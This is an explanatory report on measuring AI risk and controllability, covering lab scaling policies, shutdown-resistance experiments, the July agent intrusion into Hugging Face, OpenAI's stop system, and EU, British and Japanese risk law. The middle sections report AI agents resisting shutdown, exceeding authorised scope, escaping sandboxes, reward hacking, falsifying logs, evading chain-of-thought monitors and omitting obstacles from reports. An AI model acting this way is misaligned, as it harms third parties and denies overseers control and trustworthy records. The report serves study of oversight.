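Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, provides for a safety roadmap and for risk reports, some of which outsiders review. According to Anthropic's change log, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers since April 2026. This limits management's power to pick lenient reviewers. When Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version in February, it said it wanted more transparency and accountability. A commenter in the forum thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the original policy had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause and had seemed unconditional, so making commitments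 depend on other companies' behaviour was a massive change. Such commitments are also harder for outsiders to check, because they must assess the competitors too.

These levels measure how much harm a model could do, which determines when its developer must control it. They do not measure controllability in the ISO/IEC sense. The payments agent would probably cross no threshold even if it obeyed every stranger who wrote to it, because these frameworks address harms larger than the emptying of household accounts.

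### A safety case in miniature

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind requires a safety case review before it releases a model that has reached certain capability levels, and has also required one before large internal rollouts since September 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026).

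Suppose the bank claims that no email can make the payments agent send money to a stranger. Its evidence is a proof that the server refuses every payment to an account that isn't on the customer's list of payees. A reviewer might ask who can change the list. If the agent adds payees when new bills arrive, a hostile email could get the stranger's account onto the list, and the proof would not support the claim even though it was still correct.

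The bank could answer this rebuttal by letting only the customer add payees, on a screen the agent cannot operate. The safety case would then hold for payments to strangers, but not for a false bill from the tradesman already on the payee list. To be honest about this, the bank would have to state that limit in the safety case and name who had accepted the remaining loss.

Rebuttals are the most useful part of this exercise, because people who build a system tend to collect evidence that it works. But both companies use their own processes to decide whether a case is good enough. An outsider can repeat the review only if the developer shares the argument and the evidence.

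### Whether models accept being stopped

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested whether models let someone switch them off. They gave a model a series of simple problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, they told the model that the next time it used the command, a script would run and shut it down. The model had access to the script. They counted the model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

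Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Even when explicitly told not to interfere with the shutdown, one model did so in up to 97% of trials. Other models interfered rarely or never. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026) therefore argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Models also interfered with shutdown less often when the instruction to allow it was strong and clear. They were more likely to disobey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. These results give critics an alternative explanation that doesn't require anything like a desire to survive. A model told both to finish a set of problems and to accept shutdown has conflicting instructions, and it may simply give the wrong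 one priority. A better test would make both the request to stop and the reason for it unmistakable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* treats that case separately.

A payments agent that ignores a stop command loses a bank the same amount of money whatever the cause. But the cause matters for predicting whether the agent will do it again. Clearer instructions may fix the problem if the agent misjudged its priorities, but if it has a settled tendency to avoid shutdown, the behavior could return whenever the wording changes.

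*Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes three claims of increasing strength. The first is that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. The second is that future systems will do so unless developers intervene. The third is that they will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiments support the first claim but provide little evidence for the third, because the models were answering simple questions and almost nothing was at stake.

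### Whether models stay within their task

Developers also want a model to do only what someone has authorised. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, lists several tests of this. For example, OpenAI checks whether Astra respects warnings, and whether it leaves a planted security weakness alone while working on a difficult hacking problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research ran outside evaluations.

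OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. But in one set of AISI tests, run in full simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, The Next Web reported in September. Both findings can be true, since OpenAI summarised many tests and AISI's figures come from one kind of situation. Part of the increase may also reflect Astra's greater skill, because the figures count only completed attacks and Sol may have tried and failed in some runs.

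Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI warned in its change log that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It also reported that Astra could evade monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI based this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade the monitor, and it saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. The news site Transformer concluded that researchers can neither understand the model nor confidently control it.

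| Criterion | Who measures it | What an outsider could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The developer, sometimes with outside experts | Similar tests on a released model, with its safeguards on |
| Required safeguards | The developer's safety and security staff | Attacks on public products, but not on research systems |
| Staying within scope | The developer, AISI and Apollo Research | Simulations of their own design, but not the developer's internal records |
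| Accepting interruption | Palisade and other researchers | Nearly the whole test, while the model remains available |
| Safety case | The developer's reviewers | Only what the developer publishes or shows them |

The shutdown test is the easiest for outsiders to repeat and also the most artificial. Outsiders have the least access to research systems, where the most serious failure of 2026 occurred.

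### The July intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack flawed software. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI gave them fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they instead communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained some private data and full control of at least one server. OpenAI says that its own customer data and products were unaffected, and that most of the activity came from a research model it had never intended to release.

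OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that had joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Many of these agents were working on impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the evaluation, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed came from that group. The agents had found an improper way to produce the required answers, but they assumed that the scoring program would also check their method. It did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Both accounts describe reward hacking,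 which the Japanese drafters had used in 2017 as an example of what developers should look for.

Containment failed first, both between agents and around the whole group. Monitoring failed too. OpenAI had concentrated it on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and admitted that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant the agents' communication was. Staff closed some of the gaps and restarted the evaluations, but by 8 July the agents were communicating again. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected its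 agents to it four days later.

Instruction-following failed as well. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope", but the attack continued. Another agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and a third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents also held back when one of them asked the others to wait, which shows that they could accept an interruption, although this one did not come from an authorised controller. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, OpenAI judged the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

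The agents also falsified some of the record of their actions, though on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. An investigator who relied on those logs alone would have been misled in places.

METR's account also has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to review that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it called often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

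### Two pauses and a stop system

OpenAI responded by halting research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restoring them one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Under the new rules, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, they must pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

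A real incident tested the new arrangements on 20 September, when a model in training got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it was supposed to. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

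OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It resumed this work on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central stop system that the company announced in November. Each research job gets an identification number, and before generating more text, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If someone has stopped the job, the software refuses. This doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, so a model that failed Palisade's test could still be stopped. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests, although at the time of the announcement OpenAI was still extending that rule beyond its frontier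 research.

Control Room stops a model's output within 35 seconds of being instructed to. Detecting a problem and deciding to stop the model come first, and under the August rules these steps can take an hour, enough time for the fast payments agent described earlier to make 3,000 payments. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has published no independent test of the system, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Outsiders therefore cannot verify the 35-second figure.

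### A model held back

In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. In this case, the problem was instruction-following, and OpenAI found it before any customer had the model.

By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored about the same as the original Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some of them. The comparison is with GPT-6, not the shelved GPT-6.1, so it does not show how much OpenAI improved the model in between. Thezvi thought similar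 scores meant losing ground, since he expected tests to become more misleading and the challenge to become harder.

That same month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protection as a combination of model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes. Once employees use a model for their own work, it may need access to the internet, internal messages and code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring. GPT-6.2's weaker results on monitoring matter most at that stage.

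### Failure of control, or control at work

One reading of these events is that present systems are not controllable. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers doubt that better security alone will prevent further escapes. OpenAI's September incident supports this, because it came after weeks of work on containment.

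Detection, pauses and withheld releases can also be read as control working in practice. A bank does not expect to prevent every fraud, and would count noticing a theft in 15 minutes as a success. OpenAI gave up computing power and time for these measures. When it replayed the July activity with its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

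The July intrusion does not fit the second reading well. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, a week before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. The replay is encouraging but overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI had already used its findings from the investigation to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour. Based on the replay, OpenAI would probably catch the same attack again, but a new attack might look different, and a model that can evade chain-of-thought monitoring might give less warning.

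In each case, OpenAI met only one of ISO/IEC's two conditions. In July, it could stop the runs once it understood what was happening, but for weeks it did not adequately understand what its agents were doing. In September, it understood the situation within minutes but had no working stop command. Control Room is a sensible answer to the September problem if it performs as OpenAI claims. The July problem is harder to solve because monitors must keep up with models that are getting better at evading them.

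Withholding GPT-6.1 is the best evidence of control at work, but it protects only customers. In this case, Hugging Face was a third party harmed by a model that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI believes, based on its own retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the intrusion, which would mean that its released models posed less risk to the public than its unreleased ones.

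On this evidence, OpenAI can probably notice and stop a run like July's within about an hour, as long as the model does not hide what it is doing. OpenAI cannot promise that no agent will leave its sandbox. Better tests could make both estimates more precise, but they could not settle whether an hour of unauthorised access to someone else's servers is tolerable. At present OpenAI alone decides that, and if OpenAI decides wrongly, a company like Hugging Face bears the damage.

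## Which parts can be measured and which must be judged

If a system is required to be "sufficiently controllable" or "sufficiently accurate", someone has to make a decision like OpenAI's. They must measure a quantity, set a threshold for it, and judge whose losses count and how much.

### How a threshold depends on a judgement

Suppose a regulator tells the bank that its payments agent must be sufficiently controllable. The bank might measure the share of stop commands that take effect within 30 seconds, and the threshold might be 99.9%. That threshold allows one command in a thousand to fail, so the regulator must judge whose money may leave the account in the meantime and how much of it they may lose.

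The measurement can be objective, in that testers with opposite views about AI would get the same result by the same procedure. But someone has to choose the procedure, and that choice can decide the outcome. Paul Slovic's *Trust, Emotion, Sex, Politics, and Science* (1999) gives an example from American coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell, while accidental deaths per miner rose slightly. Both figures were correct, but a mine owner could have reason to prefer the first and a miner the second. Similarly, the bank can choose to measure how fast the stop command works or how much money customers lose before they use it.

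A threshold gives an objective result once someone has set it. Anyone can see that 99.95% is more than 99.9%, but no test shows that 99.9% was the right figure. Where the harm is financial, a simple formula shows where the figure comes from. Let N be the number of tasks a month, p the failure rate, L the loss from each failure, and B the largest monthly loss that the decision-maker will tolerate. The requirement is

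N × p × L ≤ B,

so the highest tolerable failure rate is B / (N × L). The bank can count N and estimate L from its records. It cannot look up B, which somebody has to choose.

Whoever makes that choice can still make it carefully, by treating similar cases alike, giving reasons and listening to the people who may lose. But two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about B, without either being wrong about the agent.

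### A thousand failures a month

Suppose the agent fails once in 10,000 tasks and customers give it 10 million tasks a month, so it fails 1,000 times a month. Suppose also that the regulator will tolerate losses of €50,000 a month. The table applies the formula to four kinds of failure.

| Each failure costs | Who loses | Highest tolerable rate | Result at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | Customers | 1 in 4,000 | Pass |
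| €900 | Customers | 1 in 180,000 | Fail |
| €20, which the regulator counts three times over | Tradesmen who did not choose the agent | 1 in 12,000 | Fail |
| An irreversible injury | Patients | None until someone decides how many injuries to allow | Undecided |

At €20 each, the failures cost €20,000 a month, or a fifth of a cent per task. The bank could refund every customer and treat the refunds as a running cost.

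In the third row, the agent wrongly rejects valid bills, and each mistake costs a tradesman €20. The total is still €20,000, but now the customers get the convenience while the tradesmen bear the losses. A regulator who gives those losses triple weight will reject an agent that would have passed if its own users had borne them. The total also doesn't show how the losses are spread. If the same ten tradesmen suffer all 1,000 failures, each loses €2,000 a month, which could put a small firm out of business.

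For the last row, suppose a different system checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, with the same failure rate and number of tasks. It would miss 1,000 combinations a month, and each miss would permanently injure a patient. Most people would want the system withdrawn. But if pharmacists working alone missed a dangerous combination in one of every 2,000 prescriptions, 5,000 patients a month would be injured without the system, so withdrawing it would do more harm than keeping it.

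Many AI developers now assess marginal risk, the difference between a system's risk and some baseline, so the result depends on the baseline they choose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises developers for using inconsistent baselines. Some compare their model with human performance. A developer that compared its model with an equally dangerous rival model could report a marginal risk of zero, even if both were causing injuries.

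Someone must also decide who should bear the uncertainty in the measurement. If testers found ten failures in 100,000 trials, their best estimate would be 1 in 10,000, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 5,400. That is good enough for a threshold of 1 in 4,000 but inconclusive for the tradesmen's threshold of 1 in 12,000. If the regulator demands proof that the agent's failure rate is below the threshold, the bank has to wait and pay for more tests. If the regulator allows the agent until someone proves the rate is too high, the tradesmen bear the risk.

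### "Judged to be acceptable"

The EU AI Act requires this judgement for high-risk systems such as the lender's credit-scoring software. Under Article 9(5), the provider's risk management measures must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, according to the European Commission's *Article 9*. Both tests are necessary because ten independent hazards that each have a 0.5% chance of harming an applicant have a combined chance of nearly 5%.

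The clause does not specify who makes the judgment. In practice, the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management system and sets its own test thresholds. A regulator or court may later disagree.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already contained the acceptability clause. It also required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces this wording to the EU's regulation on medical devices, which requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. The Commission left that qualification out of its AI proposal.

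The Commission had also read the phrase strictly in 2010, when it objected to a medical device standard that let manufacturers consider costs in deciding whether a risk was acceptable. ISO, the standard's publisher, later clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify medical devices complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised their clients to keep their economic calculations in a separate document.

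Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected AI providers to do the same. A provider can always add another filter or run another test, so it has to stop somewhere. If the law forbids it to consider costs, it will probably consider them anyway and hide its reasons, which is unlikely to earn trust.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed limiting the article to risks that providers could reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The European Parliament proposed requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant, and ensure that the remaining risk was "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final Act contains the Council's limit and Parliament's wording about technical feasibility. It omits the word "reasonably" before "judged" and the requirement to involve outside stakeholders.

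The Act is unclear about whether cost limits which measures a supplier must adopt. Technical feasibility rules out impossible measures, but not expensive ones. Read literally, the Act requires the supplier of the credit-scoring software to adopt any design measure that works, whatever it costs. Elsewhere in the same article, however, measures need only be "appropriate and targeted" and strike "an appropriate balance", which suggests that cost matters.

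Under the Council's limit, the article does not seem to cover risks that nobody can reasonably reduce through design or information. The provider would then not have to judge whether those risks are acceptable, even though that judgement matters most for them. The wording permits this literal reading, though a court might avoid it.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Court of Appeal explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) that an employer may refuse a further safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

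Suppose the supplier of the credit-scoring software is considering three measures that cost €10,000, €100,000 and €5 million a year, and each would save applicants €50,000 a year. Comparing costs and benefits justifies only the cheapest. ALARP probably also requires the €100,000 measure, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. It does not require the €5 million measure, which costs a hundred times the benefit. Under the Commission's strict reading of "as far as possible", the supplier would have to adopt all three.

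ALARP therefore favours the people at risk without requiring unlimited spending. But someone still has to judge when a disproportion is gross, because the court set no ratio. Someone also has to express the harm in terms comparable with a cost, which is much easier for lost money than for an unfair refusal.

Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads Article 9(5) as requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). On this view, the uses the Act bans are intolerable, and those it leaves unregulated are broadly acceptable. High-risk systems fall in between, and their providers must keep reducing risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. If the risk is still unacceptable after state-of-the-art measures, nobody should deploy the system.

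This reading gives providers a workable stopping point and explains why the Act regulates different systems so differently. Its weakness is that Article 9 does not mention gross disproportion, and the legislators left out the word "reasonably", which Parliament had proposed. Teichmann also acknowledges that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and that weighing them requires political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

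Fraser and Bello y Villarino also favour a standard of reasonableness, because it lets providers state openly what a further measure would cost and why they decided against it. But they add the condition that regulators should give detailed guidance or take part, and that the people affected should have meaningful influence, because these decisions depend on values. The final Act gave providers some of the flexibility they recommended, but Article 9 does not require providers to consult the people affected, such as loan applicants whom their software might wrongly refuse.

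### Whether to set a number

The state can make the judgement more predictable by making it in advance and publishing it as a number. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law, did this in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It set a rough limit for most workers, treating a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit was 1 in 10,000. It considered risks below 1 in a million broadly acceptable for both groups. The limit for the public was therefore ten times stricter than the limit for workers, and because both are published, anyone who disagrees with that factor can dispute it.

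AI companies mostly set limits on what their models can do, using the capability thresholds described earlier. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that they also define risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of the harm they are willing to accept. A capability threshold is only a proxy for a risk threshold, because the same capability can be more dangerous in some circumstances than in others. For example, a model that can write convincing fake invoices is less dangerous if banks hold payments for a day than if they release them immediately.

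A company could estimate the risk of a release and compare it directly with a risk threshold. It could also use the threshold to work out which capabilities should trigger safeguards. Suppose it will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that criminals use its model to steal more than €100 million from a bank's customers. If it expects 20 gangs to try each year, each gang's chance of success must stay below about 1 in 20,000. The company would then estimate how capable a model must be to raise a gang's chance above that figure, and require stronger safeguards for models at least that capable.

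The result depends on the estimate that 20 gangs will try. If 200 try, the risk is about ten times the limit, even if every later step is correct. The number is hard to estimate because there is no record of crimes committed with models that do not exist yet. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that companies mainly use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and keep basing their decisions on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. It also says regulators are better placed than companies to decide how much risk is tolerable.

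Supporters of numerical limits make two main arguments. The first is that providers can plan because they know when they have done enough, which the certifiers of medical devices did not know. The second is that people are treated equally. Without a common limit, one lender may tolerate one wrongful refusal for every 50 good applicants and another may tolerate one for every 500, and applicants cannot tell which is which.

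In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU confuses trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk, and they are sceptical of letting experts decide which risks are acceptable. The Commission wanted citizens to be confident enough to use AI, and proposed to ensure that systems were trustworthy by requiring conformity assessments before sale. But a certificate that the risk is acceptable does not show a loan applicant that whoever accepted it considered her interests. *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), The Regulatory Review's summary of their work, explained that the proposed Act left developers largely responsible for judging which risks were acceptable. The three scholars recommended involving the public more.

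Numbers can make this problem worse by making a choice of values look like a technical result. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications from each of two districts, and 900 applicants in the first and 700 in the second would repay. If the software approves 700 reliable applicants from each district, the approval rates are equal, but it refuses 200 people in the first district who would have repaid and none in the second. If it approves everyone who would repay, it refuses no reliable applicants, but the approval rates are 90% and 70%. A rule that the districts may differ by at most five percentage points does not settle which version is fair. The first version passes only if the rule covers approval rates, and the second only if it covers the share of reliable applicants refused, so a provider free to choose the measure can pass with either.

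Standards committees may end up making many of these choices. Defining the acceptable residual risk is a key task in Europe's planned standard on AI risk management, according to StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project on standards. The standard will have to cover everything from recruitment software to lifts, so it is more likely to set out a procedure for choosing a limit than to specify one. In that case, each provider would still choose its own figure, and following a recognised procedure could make the figure look more authoritative than it is.

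The objection is strongest when a numerical limit is given without reasons. An unexplained limit hides a choice of values, but so does the word "acceptable", and an outsider can at least check whether a provider has kept to a limit. The case for numbers is good where failures are similar, easy to count and possible to compensate, as with the €20 errors. It is much weaker where different people lose different things, because a single figure must combine losses that those people would weigh differently.

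### Japan declines to set a level

Japan's AI Act of 2025 provides for a guideline on the appropriate development and use of AI, but the government chose not to set a numerical standard for appropriateness. JANE, the business federation that had criticised the 2016 outline, quoted the draft guideline as setting no single definition or absolute level of appropriateness, and supported the voluntary approach. The government kept that position in the final text, the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), on the grounds that AI's risks and society's tolerance of them may change.

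Like the ministries' guidelines for business, the text instead refers to a level of risk acceptable to stakeholders. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters counts people who are affected by AI but not directly involved as stakeholders, which would include the account holder's husband. Under the guideline, stakeholders should take an active part in AI governance, but it also doesn't specify what happens when he and the bank disagree.

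The government received 377 comments on the draft in a week. Several people wanted clearer standards or binding rules, according to the Cabinet Office's published replies. One asked what being accountable "within reasonable limits" meant, and the government answered that it depended, case by case, on each party's role and the degree of risk. Another asked whether it would be better to avoid AI than to accept its risks. The government replied that it had described AI as contributing to economic growth and people's lives, which is a reason to accept some risk but doesn't help anyone decide how much.

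A flexible guideline can keep up with the technology and doesn't hold a small company to limits written for a large one, but it is hard to show that a company hasn't followed it. In March 2026, the health ministry asked a national hospital association to tell its members about the guideline. Two hospitals that read it could set very different limits for the same diagnostic software, and both could say they had followed it. Neither would face a fine under Japan's AI Act, which contains no penalties (One Asia Lawyers, *日本の AI 法制*, 2026).

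### Whose judgement of risk

If acceptability depends on values, it matters whether the public and experts see risk in the same way. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) summarises the best-known research on this, in which Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, whereas experts in risk assessment ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them twenty-second.

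The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year. The other groups' rankings did not, partly because those groups didn't know the death tolls. But students and League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest activity even though they estimated that it caused the fewest deaths in an average year, because they feared a rare catastrophe. Lay people also gave weight to whether a risk was unfamiliar, whether those exposed could control it, and whether it threatened future generations.

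Whether people chose a risk also seems to matter. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that the public accepted voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The figure is rough because he inferred it from accident statistics and economic data. He also assumed that people accept the risks they live with, though some may have been unable to avoid them.

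Some of the difference between how lay people and experts judge risk comes from factual error. People tend to overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes, and underestimate common diseases. Accurate figures can help correct such errors. A customer who believes that the payments agent fails once in 10 tasks may change her mind when she learns that it fails once in 10,000. If she still objects because her husband would bear half the loss without having agreed to it, her objection isn't based on a factual error.

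However, an objection that survives the facts may not reflect a considered value. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a risk. The typical answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10. People hardly distinguished a remote chance of a shock from near certainty, and few would defend that on reflection. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect and argues that regulators should not base policy on it.

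Experts are not a neutral standard either. Slovic's expert group had only 15 members, and measuring risk by deaths per year is a choice about what matters. Gene Rowe and George Wright's review of nine studies, *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), found little evidence that experts judged risks more accurately than the public, or even that the two groups reliably differed.

Experts should estimate how often the payments agent fails, because they can test it and others can check their work. Their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how to weigh a tradesman's €20 against a customer's convenience. To find out whether the people outside the contract accept the risk, the bank would have to tell them the failure rate and likely losses, ask them, and be prepared to change the agent if they refuse.

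## Where information ranks in safety law and liability law

Even if every customer and tradesman accepted the payments agent's failure rate, the rules for machines and medical devices would require more of its provider. Manufacturers of those products must first look for a safer design, then add protective measures, and only then tell people about the remaining risk. The EU's AI Act contains the same list in looser wording. Liability law, which determines who pays after someone is hurt, deals separately with whether a warning can excuse a poor design, and American courts have disagreed about it.

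### Design, safeguards, then information

ISO 12100 is the general international standard for the safety of machinery. It sets out a "three-step method" for designers, which the sensor manufacturer Keyence summarises in Keyence's *3-step Method*. The steps, applied to the payments agent, are:

1. Inherently safe design, which removes a hazard or reduces it through the product's own features. The provider could build the agent so that it has no means of paying an account outside the customer's list.
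2. Safeguarding and complementary protective measures, such as guards and emergency stops on a machine. For the agent, this could be a separate program that halts it after five payments in a minute.
3. Information for use, such as labels, manuals and warnings. The provider could tell customers that listed payees may send false bills and that they should compare each bill with the quote.

ISO (2003) explained this order in an earlier version of the standard. Measures inherent in the machine's design are likely to remain effective, whereas experience shows that even well-designed safeguards may fail or be bypassed and that people may not follow information. For example, a press too weak to crush a finger protects workers even when they are tired. A guard stops protecting them if someone removes it to work faster, and a warning label protects them only if they read it and act on it.

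Suppose strangers could use hidden instructions to commit 1,000 thefts a year through an unprotected agent. A safer design prevents 90% of them, which leaves 100. A safeguard stops 95% of those, which leaves 5, and a warning leads customers to catch 30% of the rest in time, which leaves an average of 3.5 a year. The order of multiplication doesn't change the result, so ranking design first and warnings last doesn't follow from the arithmetic. The ranking is meant to stop a provider from choosing the warning alone because it is cheapest, which would leave 700 thefts a year.

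ISO's draft revision of the standard keeps the three steps and calls them iterative, because a new measure can create a new hazard. If the program that halts the agent also blocks a customer's rent payment, the designer has to assess that risk too.

### Whether information reduces risk at all

Medical-device makers follow the same order. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, lists three kinds of risk control: safe design, protective measures and "information for safety", in that order of priority. The EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation has almost the same list in its first annex and requires manufacturers to apply it "in the following order of priority".

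The dispute is about whether the third item, informing users, reduces risk. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 added an annex on where the standard departed from EU law. According to the annex, the directive then in force required manufacturers to inform users of the risks left after all reduction, so this information could not reduce those risks further and manufacturers were not to count it as risk reduction.

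If the bank tolerates at most four thefts a year, the agent in the example passes with 3.5 when the warning counts and fails with 5 when it doesn't. The provider would then have to improve the design or the safeguards.

The objection is too broad if it covers every kind of information. The instruction "Check the tube for air bubbles before you connect the patient" helps a nurse prevent an injury, and hospitals can measure how many injuries it prevents. The statement "This pump occasionally delivers too much of the drug" may help a doctor decide whether to use the pump, but it does not tell the nurse what to do. ISO's later guidance on the standard classes the first as information for safety and the second as disclosure of residual risk. The Medical Devices Regulation supports this distinction, because it lists information for safety among the measures and, in a separate sentence, requires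 manufacturers to inform users of residual risks.

On this view, an instruction counts as risk reduction only to the extent that the manufacturer can show users follow it. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that their risk controls are effective, which a manufacturer can do by watching nurses use the pump. The provider in the payments example would likewise need to support the 30% by observing customers, rather than assume it.

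### How strict the AI Act's list is

Besides requiring an acceptable residual risk, Article 9(5) of the AI Act lists three things that the provider of a high-risk system must ensure when choosing its measures, in the text published by the European Commission:

- (a) eliminating or reducing the identified risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible";
- (b) "where appropriate", adequate mitigation and control measures for risks that cannot be eliminated;
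- (c) the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training for deployers.

These are plainly the three steps from machinery and medical-device safety, but the legislators left out the words "order of priority" and wrote only that "the following shall be ensured". A provider's lawyer could argue that the three duties are unranked, because the legislators could have followed the Medical Devices Regulation if they had wanted a ranking.

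Even on that reading, a provider must ensure all three, so it cannot substitute information for a feasible design measure. Suppose applicants can hide instructions in the letters that a lender's credit-scoring software reads. The provider could remove invisible text before the letters reach the model. If it instead advises lenders to look out for hidden text, it has supplied the information in (c) but has not done what (a) requires. Item (b) also depends on (a), because a provider cannot know which risks "cannot be eliminated" until it has tried to eliminate them.

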